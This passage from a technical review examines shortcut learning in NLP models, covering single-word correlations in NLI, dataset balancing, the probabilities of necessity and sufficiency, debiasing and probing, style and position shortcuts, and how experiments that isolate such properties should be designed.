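The result depends heavily on n. If the word occurred in 40 hypotheses, again with half of them contradictions, z would be 2.2 and the test would not flag it. If it occurred in 40,000, a share of 34.5% would be enough for the test to flag it, barely above the 33.3% expected by chance. This is why the test flags many more words in SNLI than earlier methods, which looked for words with extreme shares. The words "for" and "to" have the highest z-scores for the neutral label, which fits the habit of adding a purpose. But a high z-score shows only that a correlation exists, not that it is strong enough to do much harm.

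Gardner and colleagues tested whether correlations between single words and labels affect models by feeding them one-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores with the 50 lowest. ALBERT, a relative of BERT, was fine-tuned on SNLI and gave the label a higher probability for the high-scoring words than for the low-scoring ones, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. In a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on RTE, a much smaller NLI dataset, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points.

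These models had clearly learned the correlations, but the test is weak evidence about errors on real sentences. With only one word as input, even a model that interprets whole sentences correctly might favour the label that usually goes with that word. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not reflect how a model treats the words in context.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the correlations matter for generalisation. Earlier researchers had classified some SNLI examples as ambiguous and found that models generalise better when trained on that subset. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer flagged words in it than in a random sample of the same size. This fits their view, although the ambiguous examples may also help models for other reasons.

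Their analysis also helps explain why hand-editing a dataset doesn't always remove its artifacts. They prove, under strong assumptions, that edits remove single-word correlations if the edits change the label half of the time. In an edited set of BoolQ's yes/no questions, edits involving the median word changed the label 43% of the time, and almost none of the words remained significantly correlated with the answer. In an edited set of IMDB reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the correlations looked much the same overall as before.

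### Informative words and words that matter

Eisenstein (2022) replied to the claim that all single-word correlations have the same status in *Informativeness and Invariance*. In a dataset whose reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in the sentence "the pizza was amazing" predict a positive label. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" keeps the sentence positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. A feature is uninformative if knowing it doesn't change the probability of the label. The label is counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing the feature in a given text never changes the label. Eisenstein uses a toy grammar to show that neither property implies the other.

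Every sentence in the grammar has a topic, a verb phrase and an adjective. The topic is pizza or sushi, and the sentence as a whole is positive or negative. A number α between −1 and 1 controls how the two go together:

- P(pizza, positive) = P(sushi, negative) = (1 + α)/4
- P(pizza, negative) = P(sushi, positive) = (1 − α)/4

The probability of a positive sentence given "pizza" is therefore (1 + α)/2. If α is 0.6, this is 80%, so "pizza" is informative even though swapping it for "sushi" would never change the sentiment.

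Two more probabilities set how often sentences contain negation. A positive sentence has the form "was delicious" with probability β₊ and "wasn't disappointing" otherwise. A negative sentence has the form "was disappointing" with probability β₋ and "wasn't delicious" otherwise.

| Part of the sentence | Can changing it change the sentiment? | When is it uninformative about sentiment? |
|---|---|---|
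| Topic (pizza, sushi) | No | α = 0 |
| Verb phrase (was, wasn't) | Yes | β₊ = β₋ |
| Adjective (delicious, disappointing) | Yes | β₊ = 1 − β₋ |

Suppose one sentence in ten is negated, regardless of sentiment, so that β₊ and β₋ are both 0.9. "Wasn't" is then uninformative, although adding it reverses a sentence's sentiment. "Delicious" predicts a positive label 90% of the time. To make all three parts uninformative, α has to be 0 and half of all sentences have to be negated. No real set of reviews looks like that, and a larger grammar would need even more coincidences. Single words will therefore predict labels in almost any natural dataset, even if no one's bias affected how the dataset was made.

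Eisenstein concludes that researchers should worry most about words such as "pizza", which help predict the label even though changing them wouldn't change it. Which foods get good reviews can easily differ between places, while the meaning of "delicious" is fairly stable. Statistics alone can't identify these words, because someone has to know the task well enough to say that a review's topic doesn't determine its sentiment.

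This is a good reason to treat "pizza" and "delicious" differently, but a word that really does affect the label can still cause failures. In the example with β₊ and β₋ at 0.9, a model that looks only at the adjective is right 90% of the time. In a domain where half of the sentences are negated, its accuracy falls to 50%. Gardner and colleagues had this kind of failure in mind. Eisenstein also points out that invariance treats "wasn't" and "delicious" alike, since changing either can reverse the sentiment. It therefore can't explain why a rule based on "not" alone seems worse than one based on "delicious" alone.

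### How far should balancing go?

Balancing a dataset so that each word occurs equally often with every label removes single-word correlations. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this would leave other spurious correlations in place, and that balancing further could remove useful information.

Their first example is a training set of four phrases: "very good" (positive), "very bad" (negative), "not good" (negative) and "not bad" (positive). Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set meets the standard for a competency problem. A model can still get every training example right by memorising the word pairs. It will then label "not very good" as positive, because the phrase contains "very good", and it can only guess at "good" alone.

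Results from trained models support the same point. BERT learned the ordered-pair shortcut of Bastings and colleagues almost perfectly, even though the z-test would flag neither of the shortcut's indicator tokens. A balanced vocabulary therefore doesn't protect a model from shortcuts that involve several words.

Schwartz and Stanovsky use the XOR function to show that balancing pairs of words, as well as single words, can leave nothing to learn. XOR returns 1 if its two binary inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. Neither input predicts the result on its own, but the two together determine it. Balancing the pairs would mean adding an example with the opposite label for each one, so the pairs would no longer predict the label either. Similarly, if the longest text in a dataset has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words removes all the information about the labels.

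Hardly anyone would balance a dataset that thoroughly, so the extreme case doesn't count against moderate balancing. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation, and they leave open whether some intermediate amount would be ideal. But their argument undermines the idea that spurious correlations can be defined by the number of words involved. Gardner and colleagues admit that their choice of what counts as a simple feature is "somewhat arbitrary". They even make an exception for a correlation in the task of deciding whether a prepositional phrase belongs to a verb or a noun. The combination of "have" and "of" predicts the answer almost perfectly, but they don't call this an artifact because "of" hardly ever attaches to "have" in modern English.

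Schwartz and Stanovsky also question whether balancing is desirable. Writers leave much unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with what is usually true, for example that people are happy to receive a gift. A model that learned from perfectly balanced data would have no such defaults. But they think a model should not fall back on social stereotypes.

Defaults become a problem when a model uses them without signalling uncertainty. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a RoBERTa-large sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could be praise or a complaint. The model labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence, and three salience methods all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most important words. They acknowledge that one example is little evidence of how often this happens, but it supports their suggestion that models should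 be able to abstain or ask for more information, since neither label would have been right.

### Necessary and sufficient features

The disagreement so far is about whether a model should use a word that affects the label but doesn't determine it. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe such words more precisely by asking separately whether changing the word would change the label and whether adding it would be enough to produce the label.

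They begin with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. A common cause C, such as the person who writes a review, influences all the words X₁, …, Xₙ in the text. Each word may in turn influence the label Y. A word can therefore become correlated with the label in two ways:

- C influences both the word and the label. Search engines, for example, may return mostly positive reviews of famous films, so "Titanic" goes with positive labels although the title doesn't make a review positive.
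- The word influences the label directly. Adding "not" to "the film is good" changes the sentiment.

A word can correlate with a label both because of its meaning and because of how the dataset was written. For example, "not" often makes a hypothesis contradict its premise, and the crowd workers' habit of using "not" to write contradictions strengthens the correlation between the word and the contradiction label.

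To measure the direct influence, Joshi and colleagues borrow two quantities from the theory of causation. The probability of necessity (PN) of a feature value xᵢ for a label y is

PN = P(Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y = y).

X₋ᵢ stands for the rest of the text, and Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) is the label that the example would have if one replaced xᵢ with something else. To compute PN, one starts with an example that has the feature and the label, replaces the feature with a random alternative that fits the context, and asks how likely the label is to change. The probability of sufficiency (PS) works the other way round:

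PS = P(Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y ≠ y).

Here, one adds the feature to an example that has neither the feature nor the label, and asks how likely the label is to appear. Both formulas apply to a single context, and averaging each over contexts gives one value for the feature as a whole.

The sentiment of "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" doesn't depend on the director's name. The name therefore has a low probability of necessity (PN) and a low probability of sufficiency (PS), and a good model should ignore it.

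The hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time". If one blanks out "not", nobody can tell what the label should be, so the word has high PN. But its PS is low, because many hypotheses contain "not" without contradicting their premise. A good model has to use "not" together with the rest of the sentence.

Word overlap between premise and hypothesis is another feature of this kind. The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "actor" with "teacher", "paid" with "liked" or "doctor" with "guard" makes the hypothesis neutral, but replacing "the actor" with "an actor" does not. If these four edits were equally likely, the PN of overlap for this example would be 3/4. The PS of overlap is low, as the example pairs in HANS show.

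Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS. They acknowledge that this makes nearly every word somewhat spurious, because context can change the effect of almost anything. This is close to Gardner and colleagues' position, but the two groups disagree about how a model should treat such features. Joshi and colleagues argue that when a feature has high PN, the right answer depends on it, so a model that became insensitive to it would make more mistakes.

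The distinction is useful but hard to apply exactly. Both quantities depend on what the label would have been if the text were different, so measuring them usually means asking people to label altered examples. The values also vary with context. For example, "Titanic" matters a lot in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic". Joshi and colleagues usually rely on knowledge of the task to decide whether PN is high or low, much as Eisenstein recommends.

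### Balancing the data and erasing the feature

The two kinds of feature should respond differently to attempts to make a model more robust. To test this, Joshi and colleagues needed a feature that was certainly irrelevant, so they added "!!" to the end of hypotheses in MNLI. A quarter of the examples had it, and 90% of those were neutral. For a feature with high PN, they used word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. They counted a pair as high-overlap if more than 80% of the words in the hypothesis also occurred in the premise, and as low-overlap if fewer than 20% did.

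They first balanced the labels within each group, so that neither "!!" nor overlap predicted the answer. Then they trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on the other. The choice of group hardly affected accuracy for "!!", but it did for overlap. Models trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, especially on entailments, even though overlap and label were uncorrelated in the training data.

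Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the different kinds of inference the groups require. A high-overlap entailment may depend on a synonym, as when "It stayed cold for the whole week" entails "It stayed cold for the entire week". A low-overlap entailment may require knowledge of the world, such as the fact that northern Canada is cold. Balancing the labels doesn't teach a model to make inferences that are missing from its training data.

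In the second experiment, they tried to erase the features from the model's internal representations. Their method trains a linear classifier to detect a feature, removes the direction in the representation that the classifier uses, and repeats. After about 300 rounds, overlap was much harder to detect, and task accuracy had fallen sharply for high-overlap pairs that are not entailments. Erasing "!!" had little effect on accuracy.

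Both results are what one would expect if models need features with high PN. But "!!" and overlap differ in more than necessity: "!!" is an artificial mark that leaves the rest of the text unchanged, while overlap is a natural property that comes with different sentences, words and topics. Any natural feature, even an irrelevant one, might cause problems when a model moves between groups. Directors' names would have made a fairer comparison, because they are natural but have low PN.

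### RoBERTa's two scores on high-overlap pairs

The same reasoning raises a problem for challenge sets. If a feature has low PN, a tester can change it and check that the model's answer stays the same. This doesn't work for "not" or for overlap, because changing them often changes the correct answer. The tester instead has to keep the feature and change something else so that the correct answer changes. If the model then fails, it may be because it doesn't understand the new material, rather than because it relies on the feature.

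Joshi and colleagues demonstrated this by testing overlap in two ways. They fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-large on MNLI, then tested both on HANS and on the high-overlap examples in MNLI's own development set:

| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | High-overlap MNLI, entailment | High-overlap MNLI, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
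| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa-large was 43.7 points worse on non-entailments than on entailments in HANS, but only 3.5 points worse in MNLI. The HANS gap looks like heavy reliance on word overlap, but a model that simply answered "entailment" whenever the words overlapped would have failed on both sets.

This is probably because the non-entailments in HANS use constructions that are rare in MNLI. A model has to account for the effect of "probably" to classify "Probably the artists saw the authors" as not entailing "The artists saw the authors". Other examples require it to interpret the passive voice. The score of 56.2% therefore reflects both overlap and unfamiliar constructions.

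Overlap may still play a part, deciding the answer when the model doesn't understand the rest. BERT-base's mistakes on HANS were again almost all in one direction, which unfamiliarity alone doesn't easily explain. The MNLI score may also overstate the model's ability. A crowd worker who turned a premise into a contradiction by adding "not" produced a high-overlap pair that a model could label correctly from the negation alone. HANS shows that overlap can mislead these models, but neither test reliably measures how much.

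This also affects comparisons between properties. If models do worse on one challenge set than on another, the property that the first set targets isn't necessarily more harmful, because its examples may contain more that the models have never seen. A fair comparison would need test sets that are equally unfamiliar, or a direct check of how the models handle the same constructions without the suspected feature.

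### Debiased models still encode the bias

A model that stops making biased predictions might be expected to lose track of the biased feature. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that the opposite often happens. They studied methods in which a weak model learns the shortcut and the main model then gives less weight to examples that the shortcut already solves. In one of these, debiased focal loss, the loss for an example is

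−(1 − p_b)^γ log p_m,

where p_b and p_m are the probabilities that the weak model and the main model give to the correct label, and γ sets the strength. With γ = 2, an example that the weak model gets right with 90% confidence has a weight of 0.01. If the weak model gives the correct label only 20%, the weight is 0.64.

To measure how easily a feature can be extracted from a model's representations, Mendelson and Belinkov trained a linear classifier, or probe, to detect it. They scored the probe by minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the correct answers to someone who already has the representations. Without the representations, 10,000 yes/no answers take 10,000 bits. If the probe reduces this to 2,500, the compression is 4. Higher compression means the feature is easier to extract.

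The table shows results for BERT models trained on MNLI. Both debiasing methods train a very small BERT, the weak model, alongside the main one. Product of experts adds the two models' log-probabilities during training, so the main model has less to learn from examples the weak one can solve.

| Model | Compression, overlap | HANS overlap, non-entailment | Compression, subsequence | HANS subsequence, non-entailment |
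|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 73.1% | 4.3 | 27.2% |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.9 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

The models that did best on HANS also made overlap easiest to extract. Increasing γ from 1 to 4 raised the compression further. Across biases and datasets, Mendelson and Belinkov found a positive correlation between robustness and extractability in six of seven cases. The exception was negation in MNLI, where some debiased models did no better on the hard examples but still encoded more about negation. Each correlation is based on only six to eight models, and accuracy on HANS varied a lot between training runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

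They avoid calling the extra information harmful, and it may be harmless when the feature is necessary. To interpret "not good", a model has to represent "not", so a probe can still find the word even if the model no longer treats it as decisive. Joshi and colleagues tested this with sequences of ten numbers, which avoid the differences between "!!" and overlap. In one task, the label was 1 if the first two numbers were the same, and the presence of the number 2 was irrelevant. In the other, the presence of a 2 reversed the label. They varied how strongly the 2 was correlated with the label and trained LSTMs on each version. As the correlation weakened, the 2 became harder to extract when it was irrelevant, but when it was necessary it remained easy to extract even with no correlation.

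Their results on MNLI were less uniform. Balancing the data by dropping examples barely changed the compression for overlap (3.5 to 3.6) but reduced it for "!!" from 47.6 to 10.2. Product of experts lowered the figure for "!!" only to 42.9, and debiased focal loss raised it slightly to 48.5. An irrelevant feature can therefore also remain easy to extract. Finding "not" in a model's representations doesn't show whether the model answers "contradiction" whenever the word appears or uses it to work out what the sentence means.

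## The case for other properties: position, style, topic and level of abstraction

Context, token order and single-word correlations all concern particular words. A model can also learn shortcuts from where answers usually appear in a passage, how formal a text is or what it is about. Zhou and colleagues argue that planted words and punctuation marks are unlikely to mislead sophisticated language models, and that experiments limited to them leave subtler shortcuts untested. If so, planted words are a poor proxy for other shortcuts, even when they are combined or ordered in different ways.

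### Eight candidate properties

| Property | What the shortcut depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between two texts | How many words the texts have in common | An NLI model answers "entailment" when the premise contains every word of the hypothesis |
| Absolute position | Where something is, counted from the start of the text | A question-answering model takes its answer from the first sentence |
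| Length | The number of words | An NLI model answers "neutral" when the hypothesis is long |
| Word category | Whether the text contains any member of a class of words | A model gives high ratings to reviews that name a country and low ones to reviews that name a city |
| Register | How formal the language is | Professional critics write formally and give lower ratings, so a model marks formal reviews down |
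| Author style | How a particular person writes | A model gives high ratings to reviews that sound like Shakespeare |
| Topic | What the text discusses, whatever opinion it expresses | A model predicts the rating for a beer's palate (its feel in the mouth) from whether the review also discusses aroma |
| Sentiment towards an unrelated aspect | The opinion about something other than the target | A model predicts the palate rating from praise for the aroma |

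Several of these properties have nothing to do with the order of two tokens. Shuffling a text's words does not change its length, and a sentence's position does not depend on what it contains. Register and author style are harder to separate from context, because they usually show in many words taken together. But if "context" covers every combination of words, it includes almost all shortcuts except single-word ones, and no longer helps explain why some shortcuts do more harm than others.

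Grammatical templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech, are another candidate. The properties can also occur together, as style and length often do when people or models judge which of two texts is better. *Style over Substance* (2026) examines such judgements in EmoPrefer, a dataset of preferences between descriptions of emotions, and reports that almost no signal remains in the labels after style is removed. A model trained on those labels would have little to learn besides style, so the problem would lie more in the labels than in the model.

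### How two surveys divide them

Du and colleagues sort shortcuts into four groups: lexical, overlap, position and style. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, survey a different setting, in which a language model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. They separate "instinctive" shortcuts, which are preferences the model already has from training, from "acquired" ones, which it learns from the examples in the prompt. They divide the acquired shortcuts into six groups: lexicon, concept, overlap, position, text style and group dynamics. Group dynamics covers cues from the other answer options. For example, a model may prefer an odd number when the other options are even.

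The two surveys disagree about which words can be shortcuts. Du and colleagues describe lexical shortcuts as mainly function words, numbers and negation words. Song and colleagues say any text can be a shortcut, including letters, signs and whole sentences that recur, and cite evidence that large language models rely more on content words than on stop words such as "the". The name "Spielberg" fits Song and colleagues' description much better.

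Du and colleagues treat position as one group, while Song and colleagues divide it into two. Song and colleagues use "position shortcut" for cases where a model has learned from the prompt's examples that the answer comes at the start of a text. They classify a preference for the first answer option, whatever the options contain, as an instinctive shortcut, because it comes from the model's sensitivity to the format of the prompt. "Position" can therefore refer to something in the data or to a bias the model had before it saw the data.

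Zhou and colleagues class the shortcut in the countries and cities experiment as an occurrence shortcut, together with single words, and reserve "concept" for what a text discusses. Song and colleagues cite the same experiment as an example of a concept shortcut. A link between country names and high ratings in a real dataset would therefore count as evidence for words under the first scheme and for concepts under the second. Length has no group of its own in either survey. Du and colleagues mention it as a by-product of how crowd workers write hypotheses, and connect it to overlap.

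Such groupings may be more useful for finding shortcuts than for explaining them. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have a language model propose possible shortcuts and tag each one as lexical, structural or relational. They don't use the tags afterwards, but keep them because asking for a tag led to more varied proposals.

### How Zhou and colleagues built seven shortcuts

Zhou and colleagues compared several properties in one experiment. They used three datasets: Yelp reviews with ratings from one to five, the four emotion labels from Go Emotions, and beer reviews with separate ratings for palate, aroma and appearance. They planted seven types of shortcut, which they group into three classes.

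The occurrence class has three types:

- For the single term, they added "honestly" at the start of a random sentence.
- For the synonym type, they added one of 15 phrases, such as "to be honest" or "frankly speaking".
- For the category type, they began the text with "I wrote this review in" and the name of a country or a city. None of the names in the test sets occurred in training.

The style class has two types, register and author. Llama2-70B, a large language model, rewrote each text in formal or casual language for the register type, and in the style of William Shakespeare or Ernest Hemingway for the author type.

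Both types of concept shortcut use the beer reviews, and the task is to predict the palate rating. For concept occurrence, each palate review was joined to a review of either aroma or appearance, regardless of the added review's rating. For concept correlation, each palate review was joined to an aroma review with the same rating.

A parameter λ controls the strength of each shortcut. For every type except concept correlation, the probability that a text has the feature is

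P(feature | label) = λ × base(label).

The base probability rises with the label. On Go Emotions, it rises in equal steps from 0 for neutral to 1 for excitement, so at λ = 0.6, 60% of the excited texts and 40% of the joyful texts in the training set contain "honestly". When a shortcut has two variants, a text that doesn't get the first gets the second, for instance a city instead of a country. For concept correlation, λ is the probability that Zhou and colleagues paired a palate review with an aroma review of the same rating.

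Each model was then tested on a normal test set, with this pattern at full strength, and on a reversed one. If the four emotions are equally common, a model that relies only on the word "honestly" does best by answering "excitement" when the word appears and "neutral" when it doesn't. It would be right on half of the normal test set and none of the reversed one.

### What happened when the correlation was reversed

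The table gives the drop in macro-F1 between the two test sets at λ = 1. The F1 score for a label combines the share of the model's predictions of that label that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages these scores over the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The last three columns give results for methods designed to resist shortcuts. A2R and CR first select the part of the text that should determine the label. AFR fine-tunes BERT and then retrains its last layer with more weight on kinds of example that are rare in the training data.

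| Dataset and shortcut | BERT | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama3-8B | A2R | CR | AFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go Emotions, single term | .481 | .320 | .110 | .229 | .150 | .308 | .450 |
| Go Emotions, synonym | .337 | .084 | .023 | .191 | .161 | .160 | .448 |
| Go Emotions, category | .427 | .019 | .010 | .011 | .011 | .346 | .336 |
| Go Emotions, register | .491 | .359 | .367 | .315 | .289 | .185 | .490 |
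| Go Emotions, author | .451 | .313 | .340 | .367 | .316 | .232 | .426 |
| Beer, concept occurrence | .128 | .010 | .019 | .019 | .188 | .060 | .153 |
| Beer, concept correlation | .211 | .025 | .089 | .226 | .165 | .212 | .222 |

On Go Emotions, BERT did badly with every type of shortcut. Register caused a slightly larger drop than "honestly" (.491 against .481), but the gap is well within the variation between training runs, and in plain accuracy "honestly" caused the larger drop (71 points against 59). On Yelp, the single term caused a larger drop (.310) than register (.215), while category and author style both caused drops of .334. BERT's results therefore give little reason to think that either subtle or crude shortcuts are worse.

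The pattern is clearer for the three Llama models on Go Emotions. The difference between countries and cities had almost no effect on any of them, but their scores all fell by more than .3 when register or author style pointed to the wrong label. The effect of the word "honestly" was in between and varied a lot. For Llama3-8B, the five types rank in the same order by plain accuracy, which fell by less than one point for category and by 57 points for author style.

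None of the three robust methods resisted every type of shortcut. The category shortcut barely affected A2R, but both style shortcuts lowered its score by about .3. CR did better than A2R on style and much worse on category. Both also started with lower scores than BERT. A2R's macro-F1 on the normal test set with "honestly" was .530, against .834 for BERT, so its drop may be smaller partly because it learned less about the task.

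The largest drop for any Llama model came from the simplest shortcut. On Yelp with "honestly", Llama2-13B fell by .562, from .723 to .161, while the smaller Llama2-7B lost only .042. This result deserves little weight because the variance column contains a spreadsheet error, which suggests a single run, and Zhou and colleagues don't mark the drop as statistically significant.

That model's scores are also inconsistent. Its accuracy on the unmodified Yelp reviews was 17.6%. About half of the reviews in the normal test set had no "honestly" added. Even if that half included every review the model had classified correctly, and it got the whole other half right, its accuracy on the normal test set could be at most 17.6 + 50 = 67.6%. The paper reports 72.7%. Unless the two test sets contained different reviews, the evaluation probably contains an error. At λ = 0.8, the same model's drop was .025.

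Macro-F1 is unreliable more generally for the Llama models on Yelp. Yelp's five ratings are equally common, so macro-F1 and accuracy should be close, but Llama3-8B's drop for register was .251 in macro-F1 and only .086 in accuracy. Perhaps the model sometimes answered outside the five-point scale, which macro-F1 would count as an extra label in its average.

### Does abstraction explain the pattern?

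The five Go Emotions types range in level of abstraction from one word to a set of synonyms, a category of words and a style. If abstraction determined how much harm a shortcut does, the drops should rise or fall steadily along this scale. For Llama3-8B they fall and then rise (.229, .191, .011, .315 and .367). BERT's drops show no trend either.

The amount of altered text fits the Llama results better. The category shortcut appears only in an opening sentence unrelated to the writer's feelings, which a capable model can easily ignore, whereas rewriting a text in another style changes nearly every sentence. A2R's results are also consistent with this explanation. A2R selects whole sentences, so it can leave out the one that names a country, as Zhou and colleagues suggest, but it cannot remove a style that runs through all of them.

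Rewriting also seems to blur the emotion the model is supposed to detect. After training on texts in the two authors' styles, Llama3-8B scored 84.0% on the original texts but only 74.8% on the normal test set of rewritten ones, even though the shortcut should have helped it there. GPT-4 gave the Go Emotions texts rewritten in Hemingway's style an average of 4.04 out of 5 for preserving the attitude, where 4 means "75% similar". Zhou and colleagues accept that some labels may have changed, especially for middling reviews, but don't think this affects their conclusions. It does affect comparisons between types of shortcut, because a shortcut helps a model more when the target feature is harder to detect.

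It is also unclear how abstract the models' learned rules were. The 15 synonyms were the same in training and testing, so a model could memorise them one by one. In Zhou and colleagues' example of a Shakespearean beer review, the words "dost" and "thine" would be enough to identify the style. The category shortcut is the only one of the five for which they used different words in training and testing. BERT's drop of .427 on that shortcut is good evidence that it had learned something general about countries and cities, since it had seen none of the test names during training.

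Zhou and colleagues suggest that better pre-training may make a model more susceptible to subtle shortcuts, because the model can detect subtler features, but the evidence for this is thin. Llama3-8B's performance dropped more than Llama2-7B's on author style (.367 against .313) and concept correlation (.226 against .025). However, it dropped less on register, and its drop on concept correlation was only .002 at λ = 0.8.

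The strength of the correlation made a bigger difference than the type of shortcut. These are BERT's drops in macro-F1 on Go Emotions:

| Shortcut | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single term | .481 | .202 | .048 |
| Synonym | .337 | .096 | .041 |
| Category | .427 | .145 | .065 |
| Register | .491 | .204 | .116 |
| Author | .451 | .313 | .162 |

With four equally common labels, the best rule that uses only the shortcut feature is right 50% of the time at λ = 1 and 40% at λ = 0.6. This small drop cut the effect of "honestly" to a tenth, but the effect of author style only to about a third. At λ = 0.6, both style shortcuts harmed BERT and every Llama model more than "honestly" did. Since correlations in real data are rarely as regular as those at λ = 1, style may matter more in practice than the main results suggest. However, rewriting also damages the target feature, which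 could explain the same pattern.

The two beer shortcuts show how predictivity can distort a comparison. At λ = 1, BERT's performance fell by .211 when the sentiment towards the aroma was misleading and by .128 when the topic was, which makes sentiment look more harmful. But the aroma rating always equals the palate rating in that training set, while the topic predicts the right answer only half the time if the ratings are equally common. At λ = 0.8, the two drops were nearly equal, at .056 and .054.

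Style shortcuts cause a separate problem for salience methods. Zhou and colleagues used one such method, SHAP, on 100 Yelp reviews, but only for occurrence shortcuts. "Honestly" raised BERT's score for the top rating by 1.58 on average, while other tokens had an average effect close to zero. A formal register has no short list of tokens to find, so the precision measure that Bastings and colleagues used for planted words doesn't directly apply. A method that passes their test may still not help a developer who suspects a style shortcut.

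The newest of these models, Llama3-8B, dates from 2024, and no one appears to have repeated the full experiment on later ones. Zhou and colleagues also trained the Llama models differently from BERT, adjusting only a small set of added weights, so the Llama models' smaller drops may not be due to size. A newer study of misinformation detectors, *Truth over Tricks* (2025), includes shortcuts based on style and sentiment. The style shortcut had very uneven effects, lowering one score from 98.9 to 6.5 and raising another from 50 to 100.

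### Position bias in question answering

Absolute position is easier to isolate than style, because one can move a sentence without rewriting it. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, studied models that answer a question by marking where the answer starts and ends in a passage. They used SQuAD, a dataset in which 28,263 of the 87,599 training questions have their answer in the first sentence of the passage. They trained three models on those questions alone and compared them with models trained on a random sample of the same size. The scores are F1, which here measures how far the words of the predicted answer match those of the correct one:

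| Training data | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 70.5 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| Answers only in the first sentence | 27.9 | 37.5 | 45.3 |
| Same questions, passage cut to its first sentence | 63.2 | 81.2 | 82.8 |
| Same questions, sentences shuffled | 65.2 | 81.9 | 86.2 |

After training on questions whose answers were in the first sentence, BERT scored 85.8 on test questions of the same kind and 12.1 on the rest. In the last two rows of the table, the questions are the same but most of the loss disappears, which rules out the explanation that questions about first sentences are easier or of a different type. Shuffling spreads the answers over the passage, so position no longer predicts them. Cutting the passage to its first sentence leaves the answer near the start, but choosing from the first sentence no longer narrows the choice.

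This shortcut depends partly on the absolute positions of words, not on which of two words comes first. In another test, Ko and colleagues gave BERT random position numbers that increased through the passage, so that the words kept their order but not their exact positions. The score on answers outside the first sentence rose from 12.1 to 34.6. The position numbers can't explain the whole shortcut, though, because the score stayed far below that of the model trained on a random sample.

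A second remedy, a form of product of experts, worked much better. In place of a weak model, Ko and colleagues used a prior b_i, based on how often answers occur in each sentence, and combined it with the main model's probability p_i for each position:

p̂_i = softmax(log p_i + g(x) log b_i)

The model learns the weight g(x) for each example. At test time, Ko and colleagues used the model without the prior. BERT's score on answers outside the first sentence rose to 79.8. With g fixed at 1, which is ordinary product of experts, the score reached only 18.7. The biased training set therefore contained enough information for BERT to learn to find answers elsewhere, but ordinary training had not used it.

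Other positions and datasets gave similar results. BERT scored 43.1 when all its training answers were in the second sentence. On NewsQA, which uses news articles, it scored 28.0 after training on first-sentence answers and 56.2 after training on later ones. Training on the full dataset raised the score to 69.9, though some of that gain may come from the larger amount of data.

Ko and colleagues created this bias by discarding about two thirds of SQuAD. When they trained BERT on the full dataset, it scored 88.7 on answers in the first sentence and 88.6 on the others, so the natural tendency for answers to come early did no visible harm. Models can learn position as a shortcut, and word-level designs miss it, but these results don't show that it commonly causes errors in SQuAD models.

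### A test for any proposed property

A property can explain poor generalisation only if changing it changes how well models generalise while predictivity stays the same. Otherwise, the models may be relying more on whichever feature predicts the label better. To test this, one would build training sets that differ in the property and check that the best rule using only the planted feature is equally accurate in each. The five shortcut types that Zhou and colleagues planted in Go Emotions meet this condition by design, but their two beer shortcuts don't.

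The check has to include simpler features that occur with the planted one. In Bastings and colleagues' token-in-context design, for example, the indicator alone still predicts the label.

Frequency also has to match. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) describes an experiment that links actors' names in film reviews to a sentiment and varies the names' frequency independently of how reliably they predict the label. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every test review in which the name pointed to the wrong sentiment. Names in as few as 0.1% of the training reviews had a significant effect.

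The rest of the input should also stay the same, which is easiest when the property lies outside the text. A benchmark in *Bad Genius* (2026) tests systems that search documents for the evidence needed to answer a question. In this benchmark, documents that contain the evidence tend, for example, to have shorter filenames or appear earlier in the search results. A separate file sets these features, so researchers can change them without changing the question, the answer or the records.

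Overlap between two texts is much harder to vary in this way because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, changing it often changes the correct answer. Style falls between these cases. To separate abstraction from the amount of altered text, one could add a single formal or casual sentence to each example, with the same content in both versions, and compare the effect with that of adding "honestly" to every sentence. If the single formal sentence harmed generalisation as much as rewriting the whole example, the amount of altered text would be a poor explanation. Abstraction would be a poor explanation if adding "honestly" to every sentence did as much harm as changing the style.

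Even a property that passes this test may matter only indirectly, by making a feature easier for a model to pick up.

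## The case for ease of learning

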